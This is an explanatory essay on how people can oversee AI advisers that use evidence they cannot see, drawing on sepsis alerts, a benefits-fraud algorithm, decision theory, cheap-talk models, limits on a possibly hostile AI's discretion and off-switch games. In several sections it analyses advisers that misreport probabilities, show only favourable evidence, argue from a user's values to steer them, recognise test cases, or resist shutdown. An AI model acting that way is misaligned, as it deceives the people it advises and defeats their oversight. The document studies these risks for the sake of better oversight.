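# Keeping AI recommendations true to human intent when the AI uses evidence people cannot see

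## What the problem is and when it arises

An AI adviser is a system that recommends what to do and leaves the decision to a person. Doctors, judges and child-protection workers already use such systems, partly because software can draw on more evidence than a person could review. This also makes the advice hard to oversee. When a recommendation is surprising, the person in charge often cannot look at the evidence behind it, so they cannot tell whether the AI has found something important or is pursuing something they do not want.

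Hospital alerts for sepsis are one example. Sepsis is a dangerous condition in which inflammation throughout the body causes organs to fail. In 2017, a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States began using TREWS, a program that monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff when it estimates a high risk of sepsis. The program learned its warning signs from five years of hospital data, and combines a patient's history and current condition in ways that no single reading on a chart shows. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who worked with TREWS for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022). None fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly assumed that it checked readings against fixed limits.

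Suppose the program issues a sepsis alert for a patient who looks stable. Dismissing a correct alert would delay urgent treatment, while acting on a false one would mean treating the patient for a disease they do not have. The physician cannot tell from the program's record whether this alert is correct. Over two years at five hospitals, the program caught 82% of sepsis cases, but clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The physician also has to trust someone else's value judgment about how many false alarms to accept for each case caught. One clinician described using such a tool as "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool".

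The developers of TREWS eased the dilemma by giving up the earliest warnings, those for which the program had evidence but the physician did not yet have any. Clinicians had asked for alerts that they could verify, so the developers made the program wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerted anyone. Staff could then check the warning at the bedside, and Henry and colleagues think that this helped them to trust it.

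### Recommendation, hidden evidence and intent

A recommendation is any message from an AI that informs a decision a person then makes. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) counts a suggested action, a risk score, a highlighted image or any other summary of what the machine has received as a recommendation. Advice differs from an order because the adviser has no authority over the person advised. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses this definition to sort experiments on human-AI teams. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and is responsible for the decision.

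Hidden evidence is information that the AI uses for its recommendation but the operator cannot see or read. Operators usually also have evidence that the AI lacks. An emergency physician told Henry and colleagues that the sepsis program "can't help you with what it can't see". For example, a doctor may know of a disease that runs in the patient's family, and a judge watches the defendant in court.

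Intent needs more care. It means what the operator would choose, by the operator's own values, with the AI's evidence in hand. What the operator wants at this moment can be something else. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a warehouse example with numbers. A robot's standard routine proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. For the floor operator a safe retrieval is worth 430 points on average and a retrieval from a damaged rack costs 840. The operator puts the chance of damage at 30%, so the expected value is

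0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

and the operator wants the robot to go ahead. But the robot's depth cameras and force sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket. With that one fact the operator's own values put the retrieval at −840, and the operator would stop it. A robot that carries out the present wish will probably bring the stack down into the aisle.

This problem differs from the older worry about badly stated wishes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites King Midas, who misstated what he valued when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. More careful instructions might have saved him, but they would not help the warehouse operator, who knows what matters but lacks a fact about a bracket.

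Intent in this sense is also easy to abuse. Nobody can observe what a person would have chosen with other evidence, so an AI with bad aims could defend any recommendation by claiming that the operator would agree if they could see the data. The definition is a standard for judging decisions and does not permit an AI to overrule people by appealing to what they would have wanted.

### Four reasons why the operator cannot see the evidence

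The remedy depends on why the operator cannot see the evidence. Sometimes the operator has no access to it, as when the warehouse operator cannot read the robot's sensor stream from the floor. The natural remedy is then to provide access, through a camera feed or a colleague who goes to look at the rack. Where that takes too long, the remedy is to agree beforehand on what a warning from the robot will mean.

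Organisations can also create this obstacle themselves. From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to flag claims for childcare benefit as possibly fraudulent. A civil servant had to review each flagged claim by hand but received no information about why the algorithm had given it a high risk score. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* that the system gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. One line on a screen could have shown reviewers that nationality was among the reasons for a score, which would have given them grounds to question it.

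In other cases the operator is allowed to see all the evidence but has no time to review it. Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year, and their staff must decide within minutes which families to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers have access to hundreds of elements of administrative data, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a tool that condenses such records into a score from 1 to 20. The workers could always check the underlying records, but the practical difficulty was knowing which one to open. Remedies therefore direct the operator's attention to particular items, either through a spot check of a few or through a second AI that points to the record the first one left out.

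The trial also shows why an accurate score is not enough to make a decision that serves human intent. The tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Workers who had access to it did not follow it mechanically, and they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Yet hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% relative to the control group. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers also considered whether an investigation would do any good, which the score did not predict. Notes from team discussions indicate that the score drew workers' attention to matters it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family. The workers knew which records went into the score, which probably made it easier to see what was missing.

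Some evidence is unreadable to people no matter how much time and access they have. For example, a doctor and a program may examine the same scan, but the program may rely on high-frequency patterns in the image that human eyes do not register. Bordt and von Luxburg give this as a case of private information that arises even when both parties have the same image. Researchers can try to translate such patterns into terms people understand, or they can test the program's advice against later outcomes without interpreting the patterns.

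Finally, some evidence would be easy for the operator to understand, but the operator is not allowed to see it. For example, an AI might advise a clinic against a drug because of what happened to a patient elsewhere, whose file is confidential. Showing the clinic the file would settle the question but violate the patient's confidentiality. The clinic needs some assurance about the file that does not reveal it, either from an inspector with permission to read it or from a cryptographic proof that a particular statement about it is true.

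Several of these obstacles can affect a single recommendation. The sepsis program uses more measurements than a busy physician can review, and it combines them in a way that is hard to describe. Identifying which obstacles are present matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A written explanation helps a hurried caseworker, who can open the record it cites, but when the evidence is a pattern nobody can perceive, people have to take the explanation on trust too.

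### Where the subject comes from

For about 40 years, engineers and psychologists have studied people who supervise automation. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which an expert committee wrote for the Air Force Research Laboratory, reviews that work and asks how it applies to AI. The committee wanted humans to have authority over the AI, for ethical and practical reasons. It doubted that a person and an AI would do better together than either would alone unless the person could understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time.

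The National Academies committee concluded that decision aids may be useful if the display lets people easily understand the basis for the advice. One of the studies it cites, by Friesen and colleagues, tested this with helicopter pilots. Pilots tended to follow a specific flight path proposed by the system even where a better one was available, but they were more likely to choose the best path when the display showed the constraints and several possible paths. The committee also saw value in showing which raw data a system takes into account, so that people can notice the system's limits. It was more cautious about explanations, which can raise trust, and with it the risk of overreliance, even when they tell the reader nothing new. It also did not regard the operator as an independent check, since people tend to start from the AI's answer.

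The sepsis interviews only partly fit this picture. The clinicians did not feel they needed to know the logic behind each alert. They relied on their own experience with the program, colleagues' endorsements and validation studies, and they could examine the patient themselves. Twenty interviews at one hospital are weak evidence against decades of experiments, but they suggest that operators can manage without knowing the basis for a recommendation if they have another way to check the result. They lose that check when the AI responds to something no person can yet observe.

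The committee also expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. AI has advanced much faster than expected, and this makes the operator's position harder, because an operator's surprise is weaker evidence of an error when the AI is more often right where people are wrong.

AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on what people want, came to the problem from theory, starting with an AI that is unsure of human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the assistance game under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which is determined by the human's values. The human knows these values, and the robot has to infer them from what the human does.

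In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot share a payoff, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The human makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.55 and a staple at 0.45. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips. A robot that takes this as a strong preference will make 90 paperclips, worth 49.5, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, at a small immediate loss, because the robot learns more from it.

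In game theory, private information is what one player knows and another does not, and partial observability means that a player sees only part of the state of the world. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes assistance games in general as cooperative games with partial observability. In the 2016 version, though, both players see the whole physical world, and the only thing the robot doesn't know is the human's values. A robot in that game would have no reason to mention a broken bracket, because the human would already have seen it.

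Later models also gave the AI knowledge of the world that the human lacks. In Tong's game, only the human knows how much each outcome matters, and only the AI knows how likely its proposed action is to lead to each one. The value of the action depends on both, so neither player can work it out alone. The game builds on the 2016 model and on the off-switch game, which is about when an AI should let a person shut it down.

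These games leave out half of the operator's dilemma because they assume that the AI and the human have the same goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that economists who study employment assume employees have desires of their own, whereas in the colleagues' own account an AI goes wrong only because people cannot specify the right reward for it. An operator who sees a surprising recommendation cannot be sure that the AI shares their goal. Automation researchers observe real people using real displays, but they mostly study whether the machine is accurate and seldom what it is aiming at.

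### From evidence to feedback

To make a recommendation, the AI first gathers evidence that the operator cannot fully see. It turns this evidence into a message, and much is lost when, for example, hundreds of records become a number between 1 and 20. The operator, or someone acting for them, may then check the message by questioning it, sampling the evidence or asking for proof. The operator makes the decision, adding knowledge that the AI did not have. Afterwards, people record what happened or rate the advice, and developers use these records and ratings to train the next version of the system.

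An error at any of these points can carry over into the next round. The Dutch benefits algorithm adjusted itself from experience, without meaningful human oversight. Amnesty International describes the result as a loop in which the system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The civil servants who reviewed those claims were best placed to interrupt the loop, but they could not see what was causing it.

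## Why a recommendation alone does not show whose values it follows

A recommendation to act under uncertainty combines an estimate of how likely each outcome is with a judgement of how much each outcome matters. The operator usually receives only the recommendation, without the estimate or the judgement behind it.

A road authority owns an old bridge, and an AI monitors it through strain gauges in the steel. Closing the bridge for a week would cost 5, in whatever units the operator uses to compare outcomes, and a collapse would cost 100. If the probability of a collapse that week is p, keeping the bridge open has an expected cost of 100p. Closing it is the better choice when

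100p > 5, or p > 0.05.

This 5% is the operator's decision threshold, the probability of a bad outcome above which they take protective action. The operator estimates the probability at 2%, based on the last inspection. Keeping the bridge open then has an expected cost of 2, compared with 5 for closing it. The operator therefore plans to keep it open, but the AI recommends closing it.

The same message could appear on the screen in two different cases. In one, the gauges have picked up something that the inspection missed, and the AI's estimate is 0.08. By the operator's own values, leaving the bridge open now has an expected loss of 8, so the operator would want to close it. In the other, the gauges show nothing new and the AI's estimate is also 0.02, but the AI weighs a collapse at 500, which puts its threshold at 5/500 = 0.01. An operator who follows this advice accepts a loss of 5 to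 avoid an expected loss of 2.

The AI may also recommend a closure because both its probability estimate and its values differ from the operator's. Suppose the AI puts the probability of a collapse at 0.04 and gives a collapse a weight of 200, while the operator's figures are 0.02 and 100. Replacing either of the AI's figures with the operator's would give an expected cost of 4, which is too low to justify a closure. The AI's own figures give an expected cost of 8, so it recommends closing. The operator can infer from this advice only that the AI's probability multiplied by its weight for a collapse exceeds its cost for a closure.

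A developer who means no harm might well choose a weight of 500 because they fear being blamed for a collapse more than for a traffic jam. The developers of the sepsis program similarly had to decide how many false alarms a caught case was worth. Watching the AI for longer does not show whose values it follows either. If it recommends closing more bridges than the operator would, it may have better evidence or it may be more cautious.

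### Letting the AI report and the operator decide

The obvious remedy is for the AI to report a probability and the operator to compare it with their own threshold. The operator closes the bridge if the AI reports 0.08 and leaves it open if the AI reports 0.02, and the weight of 500 does not affect the decision.

Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise argues in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* that information should be neutral but decisions cannot be, because they depend on the decision-maker's preferences, including their attitude to risk. In decision analysis, a utility function U(x) gives the value of each outcome x. The risk attitude is −U″(x)/U′(x), which measures how sharply the function bends. If U is a straight line, only the average result matters. The more it bends, the more the decision-maker would give up to avoid a gamble. Two advisers can therefore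 agree on the probability of a collapse and the repair bill but still disagree about closing the bridge. People can check facts, at least in principle, but Paté-Cornell holds that there is no "right" risk attitude for an AI to have.

An AI can end up with the wrong risk attitude for its user because the analyst who built it did not know who would use it or built it for a group whose members disagree, or because the system reflects decisions that a crowd of people made in other circumstances. In one of Paté-Cornell's cases, a patient's mammogram and needle biopsy were both essentially negative, though the image was still slightly unclear. An AI system recommended a surgical test. The patient declined it after a second medical opinion and was free of cancer 25 years later.

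Paté-Cornell concludes that the decision turned out to be right. The outcome is weak evidence for that, since a patient with two near-negative results would probably have stayed well whatever she decided. The case better illustrates how hard it is to separate facts from values. The patient gave less weight than the system did to the risk of a missed cancer, and more to the pain and possible infection. She also knew her own and her family's medical history, so she estimated the probability differently. Either difference might have been enough to explain her refusal, and the system's recommendation alone did not help her tell which one mattered.

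Paté-Cornell asks that users of an AI that recommends actions be able to find out its risk attitude and adjust it. A self-driving car, for example, could have a knob for the passenger to set a level of risk aversion, although this would raise questions of liability if the car crashed with the knob set to a high tolerance for risk. The right setting can also change during use. A skipper in a sailing race may accept more risk after a rival performs unexpectedly well. Such a setting presupposes an explicit utility function that somebody can find and change. A language model that has learned to give advice from examples has no such function written into it, which makes asking it only for probabilities more attractive.

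Reporting probabilities solves the problem only if the reports are honest. An AI that weighs a collapse at 500 can get the decision it prefers by reporting a risk of 8% when its estimate is 2%. The usual safeguard is to check calibration, or whether events happen about as often as their reported probabilities imply. Among a hundred bridges with a reported risk of 8%, about eight should collapse, but if the AI has inflated a true risk of 2%, the number will be closer to two.

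This check has two weaknesses. First, the operator closes every bridge with a reported risk above 5%, so nobody finds out which of them would have collapsed unless engineers open them up and examine the steel. Second, a calibrated adviser can still withhold information. Suppose that ten bridges in a hundred have a risk of 11% and the other ninety have a risk of 1%. An AI that reports the average risk, 2%, for every bridge is perfectly calibrated, but it conceals the ten bridges that the operator would have closed. A record of past reports therefore has to show that the AI's figures are right on average and that they distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones.

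Even when a probability is honest and informative, whoever framed the question has still made some of the value judgements. Suppose the authority could also impose a weight limit, which costs 1 and cuts the risk from 0.08 to 0.02. The expected cost is then 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 5 for closing the bridge and 8 for leaving it open. An operator who receives the figure 0.08 and applies the 5% threshold will close the bridge without considering the limit. The same problem arises in Paté-Cornell's military case. A commander under attack may want to delay a counterattack to leave time for diplomacy, but a system that offers only targets to strike omits that option.

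Someone also has to choose which outcomes to predict. A probability of collapse does not measure the risk of accidents on the detour, and the child-protection score in Allegheny County similarly did not show whether an investigation would help. Dividing the work is still an improvement because it removes the weight of 500 from the calculation, but the operator then needs to ask what else the AI could have estimated.

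### What a record of recommendations reveals about preferences

When a system gives only recommendations, users might hope to test it by comparing many of its recommendations with what they would have chosen themselves. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) work out how much such a comparison can establish. Their model leaves out uncertainty about outcomes. A person offers the AI a menu of options, the AI interprets the menu, and it recommends the option it ranks highest in the interpreted menu. The interpretation may omit some options or add others. For example, someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation might get one from a political science journal, because the AI has a broader idea of what counts as economics than the person does.

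The person sees the menu and the recommendation but not the interpretation. To infer how the AI ranks options, Kops and Tsakas assume that it respects inclusion, meaning that if options are added to a menu, the AI still considers everything it considered before. Suppose the AI recommends closing the bridge when the menu is "close it or leave it open", but recommends a weight limit when that option is added. It must have considered closure the first time, so it also considered closure the second time and ranks the limit higher. Kops and Tsakas prove that an AI's recommendations fit their model exactly when the rankings inferred this way never form a cycle.

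An AI's recommendations often reveal only part of its ranking. In one example, the person ranks option x above y and y above z. The AI's recommendations are consistent with that ranking, but they show only that the AI ranks x above y. It may rank z last, as the person does, or first. For instance, if an AI never recommends a weight limit, the operator cannot tell whether it ranks weight limits low or has failed to consider them.

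The whole ranking can be worked out under a stronger assumption, that the AI preserves inclusion in both directions, so one interpreted menu contains another if and only if the original menus did. Kops and Tsakas show that such an AI can still confuse options, but only by consistently mistaking one for another. For example, an AI might have exactly the person's preferences, x over y over z, but take x for y, y for z and z for x. If the person offers x and y, it recommends y, which the person likes less. If the person offers y and z, it recommends x, which is not on the menu. An AI that shares the person's values can therefore still give bad advice if it misunderstands the choice.

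To rule out this confusion, the recommendations must also satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of rational choice. Under this axiom, an AI that recommends x when y is available must never recommend y when x is available. If the AI respects inclusion and passes this test on every menu, its interpretations are correct and its ranking is known, so the person can compare that ranking with their own.

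The argument here depends heavily on the assumption about inclusion. Kops and Tsakas prove that if the person knows only that the AI always recommends something on the menu, its recommendations reveal nothing about its preferences. This holds even if the person agrees with every recommendation, because the AI may have considered only the option it recommended each time.

The proofs also require recommendations for every possible menu, and ten options make 1,023 menus. When evidence is hidden, a tester would have to control the evidence as well. For the bridge, engineers could invent cases in which everyone agrees on the probability of a collapse, then lower that probability step by step to see where the AI stops recommending closure. If it stops at 5%, its values match the operator's on this point, and if it stops at 1%, the engineers have found the weight of 500. This test works well when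 the AI's developers chose the wrong weight, but poorly when the AI recognises invented cases and gives the expected answers.

### When the adviser may have other goals

Advice from someone with different goals can still be worth taking. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of financial advisers, whom people use despite fees they would rather not pay. The paper treats the decision to delegate as a trade-off among an agent's accuracy, its values and its reach (the options available to it).

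In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She gains 2 on average by always opening it. Before Bob decides whether to open it, he learns one of the two values that the box does not contain. If he had Alice's values, his choices would earn her about 2.33 on average. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box that she would leave shut with the same information, or leaves shut one that she would open. His choices therefore earn her only about 1.92. His information would raise her average gain by a third of a point, but his different values lower it by slightly more, so she does better without him. She should let him decide if his payoff is close enough to hers or his information is good enough.

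Herrmann and colleagues also show that handing over every decision requires much more. Even if the agent shares the person's values, the person must have "total trust" in it, which means that whenever they learn the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, they come to expect at least that amount too. If the agent's values may differ, the person must also come to agree with its preferences after learning its beliefs and values. An operator who can limit the AI to one kind of decision needs much less.

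These results are about an agent that makes the decision itself. An adviser can only send a message, and an adviser with other goals will choose the message for its effect. Economists call such messages cheap talk when they are free to send and the listener cannot check them. In what is still the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a better-informed sender with different goals sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour, the sender never reports exactly what it knows, only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

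Suppose the damage to the bridge is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The operator wants the strength of the response to match the damage, from doing nothing at 0 to full closure at 1. The AI always wants a response 0.1 stronger than that. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. The AI cannot credibly report the exact damage, because if the operator took its figures at face value, it would report 0.6 when the damage is 0.5. If the operator subtracted 0.1 to allow for this, the AI would report 0.7.

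Coarser messages can survive. Suppose that the AI says only "low" or "high", and that the dividing line is at t. On hearing "low" the operator responds at the middle of the lower interval, t/2, and on hearing "high" at the middle of the upper one, (1 + t)/2. The arrangement holds only if an AI that finds the damage exactly at t has no reason to prefer either message. The response it wants, t + 0.1, must then lie halfway between the two responses:

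t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 0.3.

The operator responds at 0.15 or 0.65. At the dividing line, the AI's preferred response is 0.4, which is equally far from both. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. With N messages and a bias of b, the first interval has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. For b = 0.1 and N = 3, this length is negative, so a third message is impossible. For N = 2, it falls to zero at b = 0.25, and at that bias or above the AI's messages convey nothing.

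With a bias of 0.1, a one-word report such as "high" removes about 63% of the loss that the operator would suffer from knowing nothing. The operator could not believe a more detailed report, however much evidence the AI has. The calculation assumes that the operator knows the size of the bias, which in practice is what they are trying to find out.

Language models do not behave as this theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the sender's role, told them their bias and payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. In the ordinary version of the task, the models mostly stated the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, they scored about 0.82 on a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals everything), while the theory allows at most 0.18. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The four reasoning models often stated the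 correct intervals when told how many the equilibrium has, so ignorance of the strategy does not fully explain why they did not use it.

This result does not show that the models are honest advisers. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from the record how each model's numbers related to the truth, so it could undo the exaggeration. A vague message gains the sender nothing against such a receiver, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that the experiment cannot show what the models would do where vagueness helps the sender. An operator with a long record of similar cases could make the same correction, but there is no such record for the one surprising recommendation about the old bridge.

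The operator is in a much stronger position if the AI can show its evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which the listener can verify information and the speaker can withhold it but cannot lie. Suppose the AI wants the bridge closed and can produce photographs of any damage. If it produces none, the operator should assume the damage is below average. An AI with average damage to show will therefore show it, so silence then suggests even less damage. The same reasoning repeats until only an AI with nothing to show stays silent.

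This works because the operator knows that the AI has photographs and can understand them. If the operator does not know what is in the AI's thousand records, the AI can show the ten that favour closure and withhold the rest. When evidence is hidden, the operator is usually somewhere between the two models, able to check some things but not others. Spot checks and debate between AIs are both meant to let the operator check more of the AI's message.

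### How much discretion to give an AI that may be hostile

An operator who cannot verify the message can still limit how much depends on it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how far to rely on an AI whose goal may be to help or to harm. In its medical setting, a designer knows what share of patients would benefit from a risky treatment, such as cardiac ablation for an irregular heartbeat. The designer gives the AI access to another attribute of the patients and asks how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half of the patients need it. Each correct treatment is worth +1 and each unnecessary one −1.

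Checking the AI's answer against known statistics may not expose a false report. Suppose the designer knows that 40% of patients need the treatment. The new attribute divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, and nobody in the larger group does. A helpful AI reports this, and the designer treats exactly the right people. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report agrees with every statistic the designer has. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it.

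The designer's protection lies in choosing which attribute the AI may use. Suppose that it singles out slightly less than 20% of the patients. The AI can then no longer make the remaining group look worth treating, because that group contains over 80% of all patients, and the 40% who need treatment cannot make up half of it. The most a hostile AI can do is send the small group for unnecessary treatment. The best choice depends on how much weight the designer puts on the worst case, which Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading as the probability that the AI is misaligned. When 40% of patients need treatment, the choices are these:

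| What the AI may use | Payoff if it helps | Payoff if it harms | Best when the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that singles out 40% of patients | +0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| An attribute that singles out just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| No new attribute | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The middle option disappears when the designer already knows more. If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, each possible gain comes with an equal possible loss. The designer should then give the AI full information if the weight on the worst case is below one half, and none if it is above. A designer who sets a limit on harm can still use the AI within that limit. If 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will tolerate mistreating at most 10%, the attribute should single out no more than 10%.

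The designer may also be able to limit how conclusive the new evidence can be. Fudenberg and Liang find that a cautious designer should then choose attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove the opposite. For example, an unusual heartbeat pattern might prove that a patient needs an ablation, but no pattern can rule out that need. A hostile AI can still direct treatment to the wrong people, but it cannot find a group in which nobody would benefit. If 30% of patients need treatment, their formula implies that such an AI is worth consulting until the weight on the worst case reaches about 0.71.

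A road authority with a thousand bridges could use the same idea by closing at most ten at a time on warnings that nobody can check. If all ten closures were needless, the loss would be 50 in the units of the earlier example. But if a helpful AI found fifteen failing bridges and nobody could check its warnings, the authority could close only ten of them at a time.

Fudenberg and Liang consider only a one-time decision and an AI that is either wholly on the designer's side or wholly against it. The AI that weighs a collapse at 500 falls between these two cases, so the designer does not have to guard against it as if its goal were to make bridges collapse. If decisions were repeated, the false report in the medical example would be easier to detect because the treated patients would not improve. Fudenberg and Liang see their approach as complementary to a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues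 to test an AI without revealing which tasks are tests. Limits on the AI's discretion matter most before such tests have produced enough results, or when even one mistake would be unacceptable.

### Agreeing with the decision and agreeing with the reasons

Operators might also judge an adviser by the reasons it gives. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested how people respond when an adviser's reasoning conflicts with its decision. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

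One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For a participant who valued kindness above achievement, the researchers counted going to the party as the choice that fit those values. One adviser recommended the party because being there shows that you care. Another also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

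Participants chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision in 40% of cases. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and their decision in 31%, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative argued from values they hold. But the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so they cannot rule out the simpler explanation that some participants wanted to stay home all along.

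If the preference is real, a manipulative adviser could exploit it. To lead a person away from the choice their values favour, the adviser would do well to argue from those same values, and participants chose that kind of adviser most often. An adviser can also give false reasons as easily as true ones unless the listener can check them. The AI that weighs a collapse at 500 could tell the operator that it shares their concern for commuters and has found a worrying reading in the gauges. The dilemmas in the study contained no hidden evidence, so participants could judge each argument for themselves, but the bridge operator would have to take the reading on trust.

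The preference for shared reasons weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. Their choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons, compared with the one that matched only their reasons, but no adviser was a clear favourite. Participants declined all three advisers in 12% of cases when asked to consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf in the same situations. These choices about apologies, donations and job applicants were hypothetical, but participants were evidently much more willing to hear an AI's advice than to let it decide.

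## When an AI that shares our goals should act, ask or defer

Even an AI that shared the operator's goals exactly would have to choose when to act, when to ask, and when to defer to someone who knows less about the situation. Researchers have studied this choice mainly through models of an off switch, in which a person can stop the AI if the AI lets them. In these models, the AI defers when it waits for the human's decision even though it could act on its own.

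### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot is considering one action, whose value to the human may be positive or negative, while switching off is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

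Suppose the robot gives a 70% chance to the action being worth +10 and a 30% chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

A rational human who knows what the action is worth will allow it in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The difference of 3 is the expected harm that the human prevents. Such a human never blocks a good action, so waiting cannot do worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot might hold, and prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot free information about whether the action is good or bad, and such information never hurts a single decision-maker.

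The proof depends on the human knowing everything that matters. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that lacks a fact the human has, but not the reverse, which is the situation of the warehouse operator who cannot see the broken bracket.

### When each side knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumption that the human is fully informed. The game starts in a random state of the world, and the human and the AI each observe something about it. The AI then acts, switches itself off, or waits for the human to decide whether it acts. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the AI acted.

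In their main example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The AI obtains code for the job that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the AI knows which code it has. Running it brings these payoffs:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
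|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, which is worse than legacy code failing on the new one. Not running the code has a payoff of 0. The AI can ask the human whether to run the code but cannot tell the human whether it is modern or legacy.

Suppose the AI always asks. A user on version 1.0 faces +3 or −5, which averages −1, and refuses. A user on version 2.0 faces −1 or +5, which averages +2, and agrees. Over the four equally likely cases, the expected payoff is

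(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The users give the same answers as before, and the expected payoff is

(3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The improvement comes entirely from cases where the user has version 1.0 and the code is legacy code. The code would have worked for these users, but they would have refused it for fear of a crash. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well. An AI that shares a perfectly rational user's goals therefore does best by sometimes not asking.

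If the AI can add one word to its question, "legacy" or "modern", the user allows the code in exactly the two cases where it works, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Asking every time is again the best policy, with a higher payoff than acting alone.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one party's evidence adds nothing to what the other knows, the better-informed party can make every decision without lowering the payoff, even if neither sees the whole situation. They also prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human becomes the better-informed party, so there is an optimal policy in which the AI always defers.

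Both results also hold with the roles reversed. If the human can tell the AI everything, the AI never needs to wait. The model gives no reason to leave the decision to the human, so any argument for doing so must come from outside the model.

### Why better information can mean fewer questions

It would be natural to expect an AI to ask more often as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may ask less. In a variant of the file example, there are three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code:

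| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. A user who sees a 1 refuses, because the average of the four possible payoffs is negative, and a user who sees a 2 agrees. The AI's best policy is to ask every time, which yields a payoff of 1.

If users can see the full version number, those on version 1.1 start to agree, while those on version 1.0 still refuse. Asking every time would now yield a payoff of 7/6, but the AI can get 4/3 by running code A without asking, because users on version 1.0 would turn down code that is worth +1 to them if asked. The better-informed users end up with a higher payoff and are asked half as often.

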